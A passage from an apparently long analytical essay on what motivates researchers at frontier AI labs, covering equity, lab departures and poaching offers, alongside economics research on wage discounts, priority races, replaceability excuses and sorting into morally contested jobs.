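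Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an exit agreement that included a promise not to criticize the company, which put his vested equity at risk. He told the New York Times that the equity was worth about $1.7 million, and he has said it made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and it released former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his shares and later founded the AI Futures Project.

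His refusal is among the best evidence that an insider can mean what he says. He expected to lose the money, had no larger fortune, and refused before any public outcry could protect or reward him. But he lost nothing in the end, and colleagues who later refuse can expect the same result.

People who signed the agreements promised not to discuss their reasons for leaving or the promise itself. The lack of complaints from employees who left OpenAI before 2024 is therefore not evidence that they were happy when they left.

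### Meta's offers of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg personally recruited researchers for Meta's new superintelligence laboratory. Altman said in June that Meta had offered OpenAI employees $100 million signing bonuses and that none of his best people had accepted. Several well-known OpenAI researchers left for Meta within weeks, though one of them, Lucas Beyer, called the $100 million bonus "fake news".

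The refusals attracted at least as much attention. Amodei said that many people at Anthropic had turned Meta down, some without even talking to Zuckerberg, and that he would not match individual offers because it would be unfair to everyone else. The refusals are not clear evidence that these people cared about something other than money, because they were already well paid and their shares were about to become worth much more. In June 2025 Anthropic granted options with an exercise price of $2.38, which is meant to reflect what an ordinary share was worth then. Seventeen months later the shares listed at 35 times that price. An employee who had $3 million of shares at the June 2025 price and refused $100 million from Meta would have had about $105 million by the listing.

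Nobody could have counted on such a rise in 2025, and most people would much prefer a guaranteed $100 million to a gamble on the same amount. So the refusals are still some evidence of attachment to Anthropic or dislike of Meta. They don't prove indifference to money, since someone confident in Anthropic's growth could have refused out of greed.

Some researchers who turned down Meta later joined it. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, rejected an offer of about $125 million, then accepted about $250 million after Zuckerberg met with him. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, became famous in August 2025 for rejecting a package that the Wall Street Journal put at up to $1.5 billion over six years, a description Meta called inaccurate. He joined Meta two months later, so his refusal was poor evidence that researchers can't be bought.

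ynet's *מה באמת קורה בתעשיית ה-AI* reports that Tulloch quit less than a year after joining Meta, once its new Muse models were out, and that he may be founding a company or moving to Anthropic. Jiahui Yu, whom Zuckerberg had also recruited in person from OpenAI, left in August 2026 after 14 months, according to VietTimes' *Vì sao hàng loạt nhân tài công nghệ rời bỏ Google, Meta*. His package was reportedly worth up to $100 million. If it was worth the full amount and vested evenly over four years, he gave up about $70 million.

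A very large offer can evidently persuade people to join a company without persuading them to stay. One simple explanation is that the first $30 million changes a person's life but another $70 million doesn't, so after a year or so other things matter more. Anthropic may be about to provide a test of this, because thousands of its employees will soon be rich in cash and not just on paper.

### Where people go when they leave

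The most widely quoted retention figures come from a 2025 report by the venture capital firm SignalFire. It found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were about eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, a ratio that VietTimes repeated in 2026. These figures are already dated, because SignalFire collected them when Anthropic was a fraction of its present size, and most of its current staff have not yet been there for two years.

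Benson told CNN that very few people leave Anthropic, because they know what leaving would cost them. That is plausible, but his company trades in private shares, and people who enjoy their work or believe in the mission would stay too. Google DeepMind's staff stayed nearly as long as Anthropic's, even though its parent company's shares, which have traded publicly since 2004, have not multiplied by 35 in 17 months. That kind of growth can't be necessary to keep AI researchers in their jobs.

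We can learn more from people who change jobs than from those who stay. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in 2026 and joined Meta in August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Lilian Weng, once a head of safety research at OpenAI, left Thinking Machines because being a co-founder was affecting her health. Days later, it was reported that she was going back to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

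Moves between OpenAI and Meta are hard to reconcile with the argument that one's own lab must win because it is the careful one, since someone who believed that of either lab would not leave it for the other. The argument does fit the moves from OpenAI to Anthropic. VietTimes reports that by June 2026 more than 15 former senior OpenAI employees held important posts at Anthropic, and seven of them came from safety teams. But Anthropic's shares were also rising faster than any other lab's, and many engineers admired its models. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May.

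According to Exame, the researchers themselves mention access to computing power, influence over what gets built, and freedom to follow their own technical approach. In August, Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years to found a company with three long-standing colleagues. VietTimes' sources say he left because of organisational friction, not pay. All this suggests that people do this work partly for job satisfaction, and perhaps for status. Most of them could retire, but they keep choosing places where they can build powerful AI, and they change employers when one makes that difficult.

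Exame reports that some researchers think their market value will soon fall because AI models will do much of their work, and they want to be financially secure before that happens. This gives them a reason to earn as much as possible now and to put off any doubts about the work.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon spent about three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he had no safety project to cite. On the evening of September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he had resigned; The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* confirms the date. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, staff at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

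One employee left Anthropic after four months without any shares, because they vested only after six, he told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared for the future because people under pressure to race will skip steps. He also thought that excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pressing on.

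How much Coxon gave up is unknown. On an even four-year schedule, six months of service earns an eighth of the grant. If his grant was worth $8 million, which is only a guess, staying two more months, until November, would have earned him $1 million close to the date of the listing. An employee who cared mainly about money would have waited, so Coxon is a counterexample to the explanation that employees stay for the money.

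But Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, and he has not disclosed how many. At an event at Stanford in November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked why he didn't part with them, since that would make him more credible. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered. "I agree, it's blood money." He added that he would donate it if he thought that would change anything, according to NDTV.

The admission is probably honest, because it is embarrassing. His reason for keeping the shares is much weaker than his reason for leaving, and it resembles the argument he asked his colleagues to reject in September, that they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". He is right that OpenAI would not notice if he sold, but he could give the proceeds to charity, and at $5,000 a life even $1 million would save 200 people. He seems to mean that a donation would do nothing about AI.

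Coxon's shares in OpenAI make his warnings more credible in one respect, because they would lose much of their value if people took his advice and stopped the race. His critics can reply that giving up money is easier for someone who already has enough. Coxon may have given up a larger sum than Kokotajlo, but one that mattered less to him, since Kokotajlo risked most of what his family had.

Status could also have played a part. The post had more than 115 million views within a day or so, and people believed it in large part because he had forfeited his shares. Resigning before they vested therefore gave him more credibility than resigning afterwards would have. He may not have planned it that way, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart.

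On the day of the listing, he spoke outside Anthropic's headquarters to more than 100 protesters demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement. But he told Reich, "I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving." He thought he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and he said he might go back. These doubts make it unlikely that he acted only for attention.

He said at Stanford that labs talk insincerely about slowing down so that their employees don't leave in large numbers. If he is right, the labs think their employees are harder to replace than the employees themselves think.

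### Other resignations, and the ones nobody hears about

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril from AI and a series of connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that he wanted to study poetry. He had joined about two years earlier, so on a standard schedule roughly half of his first grant would have vested. He gave up the rest nine months before the listing, when the shares were already worth a great deal. He also left the industry, which people who move between labs rarely do. For someone who stays because of the work itself, leaving that work is harder than giving up shares.

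Alex Turner left Google DeepMind the same year. Google's shares trade publicly and its employees can sell them as they vest, so a researcher who resigns loses future grants but has no shares that depend on staying until the company goes public. Mills makes a similar point about researchers who resigned over safety before Coxon, particularly those from Google. They had worked for years and had presumably received their shares. They may have been just as sincere as Coxon, but they gave up less money by leaving, so their resignations are weaker evidence of sincerity.

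All of these people except Coxon worked on safety or governance. That could mean that safety researchers are more worried than their colleagues, that they have less to lose, or that their resignations get more attention from journalists. A pretraining engineer who quietly takes a job at a bank, or takes a year off because the work has begun to frighten him, doesn't make the news.

There must be many such people. If Anthropic still kept 80% of its staff for two years, it would lose about one in ten each year, or more than 500 people at its present size. The public knows why perhaps a dozen of them left. Some of the others will have left because of a bad manager or a new baby, some because they were rich enough, and some for the same reasons as Coxon but without posting about it on X. We therefore can't tell from public resignations whether hardly anyone leaves out of fear or many do and say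 nothing.

Payroll data would not settle it either, because the people most troubled by the technology may never have joined a lab, and so would not appear in filings or retention statistics. On the figures above, an engineer who turned down a lab in 2023 because she thought the work was wrong gave up perhaps $23 million for every $100,000 of shares she would have received.

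## What scientists in other fields work for

Pay at the frontier labs is so high that it's hard to tell what else people work for there. In many other fields, more interesting research jobs pay less than duller ones, so economists can see how much money scientists give up for interesting work and freedom.

### The discount for interesting work

The economist Scott Stern made the best-known measurement in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He wanted to know whether companies pay less when they let their researchers behave like academic scientists, who choose their own questions and publish the answers. Salaries alone can't show this, because the ablest researchers tend to get more money and more freedom at once. Suppose two researchers each have two offers:

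| | Company that allows publishing | Company that forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger researcher | $100,000 (accepts) | $120,000 |
| Weaker researcher | $70,000 | $84,000 (accepts) |

Both researchers had to choose between two jobs, and for each of them the one with freedom to publish paid 17% less. But a year later, the researcher at the company that allows publishing earns $100,000 and the other earns $84,000, so anyone who compared only those salaries might conclude that freedom comes with extra pay.

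Stern therefore compared offers made to the same person. According to *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015), lecture notes for an MIT course, Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading university or medical center, and found 66 people with 164 job offers between them. For each offer, he asked about the salary, whether researchers could publish, how strongly the employer encouraged publishing, and whether the candidate could continue existing projects.

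When Stern ignored who had received which offer, science-oriented employers seemed to pay slightly more, though the difference could easily have been chance. When he compared the offers each person had received, science-oriented employers paid about 17% less (−0.19 on a logarithmic scale). The result was similar when he left out university jobs. Jobs with excellent colleagues or a free choice of projects also tended to pay less.

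Researchers could value doing science at more than this discount. In Stern's model, a scientific environment changes a researcher's pay by φβ − α, where α is the pay she would give up to work in it, β is the extra value she produces there, and φ is the share of that extra value she can bargain for. A researcher who would give up $30,000 to work in such a place, but gets $10,000 for being more productive there, earns only $20,000 less.

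It could also be worth less, because publications help people get better jobs later, and Williams notes that Stern's paper doesn't rule this out. All of Stern's respondents were near the start of their careers, when a good list of publications is especially valuable, so part of what looks like love of science may have been an investment in future jobs.

### People who would give up publishing for nothing

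Scientists vary widely in how much pay they would give up to publish, which an average discount doesn't show. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. Some would not give up publishing at virtually any price, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay.

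In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked an earlier group of 1,400 life scientists for the lowest salary they would each accept at companies that differed only in their rules on publishing. A person's price for not publishing is the difference between the salary they would accept at a company that allows it and at one that doesn't. Some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

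These choices were hypothetical, so the exact prices are somewhat doubtful. But universities train students to value publication, so it is slightly embarrassing for a student to admit they would give it up for nothing, which makes that answer more credible.

The two results are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. Stern's biologists came from top institutions, and Sauermann and Roach found that candidates from top programmes, and those who thought themselves especially able, put a higher price on publishing. These candidates were still more expensive to hire, even at companies that let them publish, though they might have cost even more at companies that didn't.

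Publishing is also only one part of an attractive research job. Someone who gives it up loses public credit but may still have a fascinating problem and good colleagues. A third of scientists would give it up for free, which is evidence that many care little about public credit, but hardly any evidence about whether they would accept boring work. People want to publish for various reasons. In the 2014 survey, scientists wanted more money to give up publishing if they cared more about recognition from peers or contributing to society. Sauermann and Roach's 2011 working paper adds another reason, the hope of moving to a better-paid job.

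*A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that doctoral students who preferred jobs in industry had a weaker taste for science than those who preferred academia, and cared more about salary and access to resources. Frontier labs offer high salaries and a great deal of computing power, the resource AI researchers need most.

### What productive company researchers want

*What Makes Them Tick?* (Sauermann and Cohen, 2010) studied 1,707 scientists and engineers with doctorates who already did research and development at private companies, so unlike students, they could draw on experience when asked what they wanted from a job. The data came from the 2001 and 2003 rounds of a US government survey, which had response rates of about 80%. Respondents rated the importance to them of seven features of a job, from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). Intellectual challenge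 had the highest average rating (3.75), followed by independence (3.56), salary (3.49), advancement (3.42), job security (3.40), responsibility (3.35) and contribution to society (3.25).

Contribution to society came last, even though people have good reason to exaggerate how much it matters to them. The gaps are modest because most respondents called most things important, but there were so many respondents that the gap between first and last is very unlikely to be due to chance. The list did not include peers' respect, so these ratings can't show how status compares with the other motives.

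Sauermann and Cohen then compared the ratings with patent applications. People who cared more about challenge, independence or money had applied for more patents, and the link was strongest for challenge. Those who cared more about job security or responsibility tended to have applied for fewer. People who worked longer hours also applied for more patents, but hours didn't explain the link between motives and output. Those who wanted challenge or money seem to have produced more per hour, perhaps by choosing better projects or concentrating harder. Success may also partly shape motives, since successful inventors probably get more interesting assignments and learn to value them.

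A lab that hires people for their results will therefore tend to get researchers who want challenge and money, even if it never asks about motives. Some managers may select for these motives deliberately. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Motivated to Innovate*, reporting on an earlier version of the study, advised companies that want innovation to look for employees motivated by intellectual challenge but not by job security. The findings also give little reason to choose between money and interest as explanations, since the same productive person often wants both.

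### What coming second costs

Scientists who lose a priority race say the winner has "scooped" them. In a survey the sociologist Warren Hagstrom published in 1974, nearly two thirds of scientists said this had happened to them at least once.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much scientists in structural biology lose when another team publishes the same result first. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. When a team finishes a structure, it deposits it in a public archive called the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps the structure hidden until the team's paper comes out. If two teams deposit the same structure before either version is public, both must have finished without seeing the other's result. Hill and Stein treat the two teams as competitors in a race, and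 the team whose structure appears first wins.

This solves a problem much like Stern's. Scientists who finish late are often weaker researchers, and would get fewer citations even if nobody had beaten them. But the teams in these races chose the same problem and solved it at nearly the same time, so luck partly decided which came first.

The losing teams got 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. Most still published somewhere, and their chance of publishing was only 2.6% lower, according to Hill and Stein's 2023 draft. These figures leave out teams that saw a rival's result and abandoned their own work before depositing anything, whose loss may have been total.

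Structural biologists overestimate how many citations they lose when another team publishes first. They guessed that a scooped project would get 59% fewer citations, nearly three times the real penalty of 21%, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), the magazine of the business school where Hill teaches. If the winning paper gets 100 citations, the losing paper actually gets 79, so the winner has 56% of the total. By the scientists' guess, the losing paper would get 41 and the winner would have 71%.

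In the earlier example of two firms and a prize of 100, the race became a prisoner's dilemma only when a lone racer could expect more than about 58. If that racer were sure to come first, dividing the prize by the real split of citations would make the race a stag hunt, while dividing it by the imagined split would make it a prisoner's dilemma. Citations are not profits, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a mistaken fear of coming second could keep people racing when an agreement would have held. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI researchers make the same mistake.

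### Faster and worse

*Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein's other study of the archive, examines how the fear of losing affects scientists' work. A scientist who keeps improving a structure gets a better result but runs a greater risk that somebody else will publish first. The problems that promise the most fame attract the most competitors, so Hill and Stein expected scientists to rush them the most.

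To test this, Hill and Stein estimated how much attention each structure was likely to receive, using only what researchers could have known before they started. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new research, this included the type of protein, the organism it came from and earlier papers on related subjects. Hill and Stein could not simply use later citations, because a carefully made structure may attract more of them. They could judge quality more directly, since the archive records technical measures such as how much fine detail a structure shows.

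Kellogg Insight reports that scientists in the most competitive races deposited their protein structures two months sooner than those working on lower-priority proteins, and did significantly worse work. Greater difficulty alone would not explain this pattern, because harder proteins should have taken longer. The pattern was also weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Competition for credit therefore probably caused much of the rush.

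This looks a lot like Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team can win by taking fewer precautions, but a structural biologist stands to gain mainly reputation and the grants and jobs that follow from it. Researchers can apparently race to the bottom without companies competing for a market. If frontier labs lost their commercial prize, some of the pressure to be first would probably remain.

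The study involved much lower stakes than existential risk. A poor protein structure does little harm, and another team can improve on it later, so the study does not show that scientists would endanger lives for credit. An academic team also decides when its work is ready, while an engineer at a frontier lab rarely sets a release date. An engineer with the same motive would be enthusiastic about an early release or reluctant to ask for another month of testing.

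### Why a wage discount can't separate the motives at a lab

Stern could estimate how much pay his biologists would give up for interesting work because they had to choose between the two, but frontier labs offer both. A researcher who leaves a university for one of these labs may lose some freedom to choose her topic and publish, but she gets much higher pay, more computing power and colleagues who work on the same problems. Nearly every explanation in this report could therefore account for her choice.

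Computer scientists began moving into industry long before today's pay packages. Among computer science researchers with doctorates, the share who worked in academia three years after graduating fell from around 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020. Universities have since lost most of their role in building leading models, and Stanford's AI Index for 2025 attributed nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024 to industry. Even someone who wants to build such models for pleasure now usually has to take a well-paid industry job.

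Highly paid lab employees may still be willing to accept less money for interesting work. Suppose a researcher would give up $100,000 a year to work with the strongest models. Suppose also that a lab's computing power makes her work worth $1 million a year more there than at another company, and that she can bargain for 30% of that difference. By Stern's formula, the lab pays her $200,000 more than the other company, although she would have accepted $100,000 less than the other company pays. Comparing the two salaries would not reveal her preference for the lab's work.

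ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* reports Roach and Sauermann's finding that some talented scientists and engineers appear willing to accept lower pay to work at start-ups. People who joined Anthropic or OpenAI in their early years may have felt the same way. But they also received shares, so accepting a low salary could have been a bet on getting rich.

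A better test would compare offers to the same person from a frontier lab and a trading firm. Trading firms compete for many of the same mathematicians and programmers and can pay them very well, and few people think these firms' work could cause human extinction. If candidates regularly chose the lab when they thought its pay, including shares, was worth less, money could not be the whole explanation. They might have chosen it because the work was interesting or prestigious, or because it gave them a chance to make AI safer. Looking at how people choose between safety and capabilities jobs at the same lab would help to separate these motives.

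Even if the discount carried over to AI, it would explain little on its own. Sauermann and Cohen's respondents earned about $92,000 on average, and 17% of that is roughly $16,000 a year. An altruistic employee who believed that leaving would save 8,000 lives in expectation would not stay for $16,000 worth of enjoyment. Job satisfaction more plausibly explains why people stay if they have never estimated the effect of leaving, and an absorbing job keeps their attention on other things.

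### Credit where little is published

Frontier labs have become more secretive about their research. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture and training method. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic.

In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach expected that companies would struggle to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. The AI labs have recruited them anyway. John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for work he had published in detail, moved to Anthropic in 2026 rather than to a university. This may be partly because the labs attract people who care little about publishing, as Sauermann and Roach's results would suggest. For others, high pay presumably makes up for not being able to publish. Researchers at the labs can also get credit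 in ways other than publishing.

Researchers at AI companies can get credit for their work when a model is released. The GPT-4 report said almost nothing about how OpenAI built the model, but it listed the people who built it by name and role. In a memo that Wired published in June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg introduced the first researchers he had hired for Meta's superintelligence laboratory and identified many of them by the models they had helped create. It credited Trapit Bansal with pioneering work on reinforcement learning for models that reason step by step, which he had done at OpenAI. OpenAI had kept the details of that method secret, but Meta knew that Bansal had worked on it.

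Public credit can go to somebody else when a company doesn't publish its methods. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how the model was trained. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 four months later, described its method openly, and published a paper about it in Nature in 2025. Researchers who want to cite a method for training such models can cite DeepSeek's paper, although OpenAI had a working model first. If OpenAI's researchers cared most about public credit for being first, this should have bothered them a great deal. It may have, but many had other rewards, and the colleagues whose opinion they valued already knew what they had done.

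Less prominent employees get much less personal credit. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000 authors, so an outsider learns very little from seeing a name on that list. Most engineers can claim only that they work at a famous lab. The value of that claim depends on the lab's rank, so they have a personal interest in the lab staying ahead, even if nobody outside their team learns what they contributed.

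Credit that depends on what insiders know is also hard to take out of the industry. A university can count a candidate's citations, but it can't easily find out whether she rescued a failing training run. Researchers at a rival lab often can, because some of them used to work with her. A researcher who changes labs can therefore keep most of her reputation, and her new employer can replace her unvested shares. If she leaves the industry, she may have to give up much of both.

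## Experiments on harmful work, replaceability and reward

Leaving a frontier lab may mean giving up pay, reputation and interesting problems all at once, so when employees stay, we can't tell which of these they value most. In an experiment, economists can change one reward or excuse and keep the rest the same. Most of the experiments below used students, small sums and short sessions. But in several the harm was real, and participants knew exactly what they would cause by taking the money.

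### A mouse or ten euros

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) let people choose between money and the life of a mouse. In one version, 124 participants decided alone. If they took €10, the experimenters had the mouse gassed. If they refused, they got nothing and the mouse lived on for about two years in a comfortable cage. Before deciding, participants watched a video of mice being gassed. The mice were left over from animal research and would have died anyway, but participants learned this only afterwards. Of the 124 participants, 46% took the money.

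Other participants bargained in pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72% of the 36 sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a market with many traders, the price of a mouse's life fell much further. Trading made little difference for morally neutral purchases. Falk and Szech took this as evidence that markets erode moral values, but Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued for exactly the opposite interpretation.

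If markets did have this effect, negotiating a job offer might itself dull an engineer's conscience. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found a different cause. The sellers had ten chances to give in, whereas the people who decided alone had only one. Bartling and colleagues therefore varied the bargaining and the number of rounds separately. Their participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs (about $22) or have the experimenters donate 60 francs, enough for one leprosy patient's surgery in India. These are the shares of participants who were willing, at least once, to give up the surgery for 10 francs or less:

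| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Bargaining made no significant difference, but repetition made a large one, partly because the right-hand column includes anyone who went down to 10 francs or less even once in ten rounds. Of the 98 people who decided by themselves ten times, 41 never changed their price, and their choices looked just like those of people who decided once. Of the 57 who did change it, 89.5% went down to 10 francs or less at some point, but only 42.1% stayed there throughout. The counting method explains only part of the difference, because 57% of the 98 had a median price of 10 francs or less, still well above the 41% among people who decided once.

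Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat one good choice as a licence for a worse one later. An engineer at a lab who has refused one project might feel freer to accept the next. But choices did not get steadily worse over the rounds of the experiment, so the results do not support the idea that people gradually become numb to the harm they do.

Many participants were also willing to take the money even though they must have known that most people would disapprove. Bartling and colleagues asked 62 other students how most people would judge someone who gave up the surgery for 20 francs, about the price of a meal, and 61 expected disapproval. Yet 62% of the participants who decided once, without bargaining, would give it up for that amount or less.

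### When one refusal changes nothing

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested replaceability directly in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. They put 128 people into groups of eight, and each group had eight mice. Each member chose privately whether to take €10. If anyone took the money, all eight mice died, so refusing saved the mice only if the other seven refused too. In these groups, 58.6% took the money, compared with 46.0% of those who decided alone about one mouse, and no group saved its mice.

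The people who decided alone appear to be the same 124 as in the 2013 paper, so the two mouse studies are not independent evidence. But Falk and colleagues also ran a version with new participants, who could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. When they decided alone, 39.7% kept the €10. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation of €120, 58.3% kept the €10.

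Suppose a woman would need €40 to accept the death of eight mice. If the decision were hers alone, she would refuse €10. In a group of eight, her refusal saves the mice only if all seven others also refuse. If the probability of that is *p*, her expected remorse from taking the money is equivalent to losing *p* × €40, so she takes the €10 if *p* is below 25%. Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9% of participants would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. They got this figure by fitting a model to people's choices and beliefs, without observing anyone make that decision alone, so it is much less certain than the other figures. If it is roughly right, the groups killed mice that most of their members would have spared if deciding alone.

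Since 41.4% of people refused, the actual value of *p*, the chance that seven others all refuse, was 0.414 to the seventh power, or about 0.2%. Participants heavily overestimated it, and about a quarter of them put it above 35%. This overestimate probably kept some of them from taking the money. In the charity version, the groups learned that somebody had destroyed the donation and then chose again. The share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, to about 71%. Among people deciding alone, a second round changed almost nothing.

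In another version, 240 people chose one after the other and could see earlier choices. About 32% kept the money while the donation was intact, compared with about 95% once somebody had destroyed it. Only two of the 30 groups preserved their donation. This is the clearest evidence that people act on replaceability, because participants could earn the same €10 before and after the donation was destroyed, and the main difference was whether refusing could still help anyone.

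An employee who believes that rival labs have already settled the outcome is like someone late in that line. The people late in the line were right that their choice made no difference, since a second selfish choice could not destroy the donation again. The woman with the €40 price would also be right, because a 0.2% chance of saving the mice is worth only 8 cents to her. For the engineer whose departure lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, the same calculation gives the opposite result, because so many lives are at stake. These experiments therefore show that people use the replaceability excuse when it is correct, but not that they treat a small chance of preventing an enormous harm as if it were zero.

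If anything, participants overestimated their influence. First movers expected, on average, a 31% chance that giving up the money would preserve the donation, but only two of the 17 who gave it up (12%) preserved it. If lab staff overestimate their influence in the same way, they should be more tempted by the thought that they can make AI safer from the inside than by the thought that they make no difference.

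People show even less moral restraint in markets where each trader can make many deals. An abstract for a seminar by the economist Romagnoli describes an experiment that compared such markets with markets in which each trader could make only one. Moral restraint disappeared completely when traders could make several deals, mainly because participants reasoned that others would trade anyway. In such a market, the least scrupulous traders can also make all the deals themselves. This resembles the situation among frontier labs, where a few willing companies could build the technology even if most refused.

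Romagnoli's participants also came to believe that other people were less moral than they were. Perhaps this is because trades are easier to notice than decisions not to trade. Labs may misjudge each other for the same reason, since the news covers released models but usually not shelved experiments.

Some people refuse to take part in harm even when refusing won't prevent it. In the mouse groups, about 18% of those who were certain that other people's choices already meant the mice would die still turned down the €10. In the charity groups the share was also about 18%, though that was only three people out of 17. They acted as Bernard Williams thought George the chemist might, by treating their own part in the harm as a reason in itself to refuse.

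A strong social norm may make such refusals more common. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir ran a series of experiments on people's excuse that someone else will do it if they don't. The results fit the idea that a clear norm against an act limits the excuse's influence. The 2017 working paper of the same title made a stronger claim, that people used the excuse where no norm existed but not where a norm forbade the act.

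The cautious wording is easier to accept, because killing a healthy mouse for €10 presumably also breaks a norm, and the replaceability excuse still had an effect there. A norm also doesn't stop people from doing harm, as the students who gave up a leprosy patient's surgery showed. At most, it can keep replaceability from making them more likely to do it.

Frontier labs seem to have no norm against capabilities work that would weaken the replaceability excuse. Colleagues admire people who do this work well, and much of Silicon Valley instead has contempt for those who warn about it. By this account, employees would rely on the excuse less if their peers came to see some kinds of work, such as recursive self-improvement, as shameful.

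### Who takes the harmful job, and what it pays

Unlike lab employees, who chose their jobs, the people in these experiments could not choose which experiment to be in. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, studied what happens when workers can choose their jobs. In their model, a worker accepts a job if the wage *w* is at least *u* + *c* + *θm*, where *u* is what she could get elsewhere, *c* is the effort the job takes, *m* is how immoral people consider it, and *θ* is how much she minds doing something immoral.

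Suppose five equally good programmers could each earn $100,000 in an ordinary job, and a company whose work most people consider wrong wants to hire some of them. Depending on their scruples, they would need an extra $0, $5,000, $20,000, $60,000 or $150,000 to work there. If the company needs three programmers and pays them all the same, it has to offer $120,000. The programmer without scruples gets an extra $20,000 for a job he would have taken without it, and the two with the strongest scruples stay away. If the company needs only one programmer, it pays no premium. The premium therefore depends on the scruples of the most reluctant person the company hires, however strongly those who refuse object.

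Swiss industries that people consider more immoral tend to pay higher wages. Schneider and colleagues had 177 students rate how immoral various industries were, then compared the ratings with survey data on wages from 2010 to 2016. The industries they expected students to rate worst included weapons, tobacco and gambling. After they controlled for factors such as workers' age, experience and managerial duties, an increase of one standard deviation in perceived immorality went with 14.8% higher hourly pay. To avoid favouring their hypothesis, they also had research assistants who didn't know the research question choose a second set of industries. For that set, the premium was 7.4% with students' ratings and 9.1% with ratings from a broadly representative sample of the Swiss public.

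Industries differ in many ways that don't show up in such data, so Schneider and colleagues also created a small labor market in the laboratory. Six workers at a time competed for jobs at six simulated firms over 15 rounds. Anyone hired had to advise an outsider who was choosing among ten options without knowing what they did. Nine of the options paid the outsider a franc and added one child's malaria treatment to a donation, while the tenth paid nothing and removed one treatment from the donation.

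In the neutral version of the job, workers recommended one of the nine good options. In the harmful version, they recommended the tenth and wrote that it would save the most children. Outsiders followed the advice 84% of the time. Both versions took the same effort, and in both the other workers could see each person's photograph and employment record.

The harmful job paid more in every comparison that Schneider and colleagues summarise, even after participants had gained experience in the market. Before the market opened, the researchers measured participants' willingness to lie about a die roll for money when the lie could hurt another participant and the donation. Those more willing to lie were hired more often, but only for the harmful job. The model predicts both results.

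In a second experiment, the number of people hired was fixed, so refusing the harmful job only changed who did it. Workers in that job could also spend some of their own money to reduce the damage. This is almost exactly George's situation. A person who cared only about consequences should have wanted the harmful job, because she could do less damage than whoever else would get it. Yet people with stronger moral concerns were still reluctant to take it. They seem to have wanted to avoid doing harm themselves, or at least to avoid being seen in such a job.

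If that is common, it will be hard to recruit people to make labs safer from the inside, because many of those best suited to the task would rather not work there. In the same experiment, however, workers hired for the harmful job paid to reduce its harm more often than workers hired for a beneficial job paid to increase its benefit. Schneider and colleagues did not expect this. They suggest that higher pay may have let workers afford to be generous, or that workers were making up for what they had done, and they have some evidence for the effect of pay. Well-paid people in a troubling job may therefore do more to limit the damage than their choice of job suggests.

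Sorting depends on what people consider immoral, and opinions about frontier labs differ far more than opinions about tobacco. Someone who thinks AI development is reckless may turn down every lab, while someone equally frightened who believes a careful lab lowers the risk may be keener than anyone else to work there. Sorting could therefore leave one lab with the people who worry least and another with many who worry a great deal. Sorting could also change quickly after a scandal. Schneider and colleagues cite a report that Facebook struggled to attract top talent after people learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused its users' data.

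### Recognition and meaning

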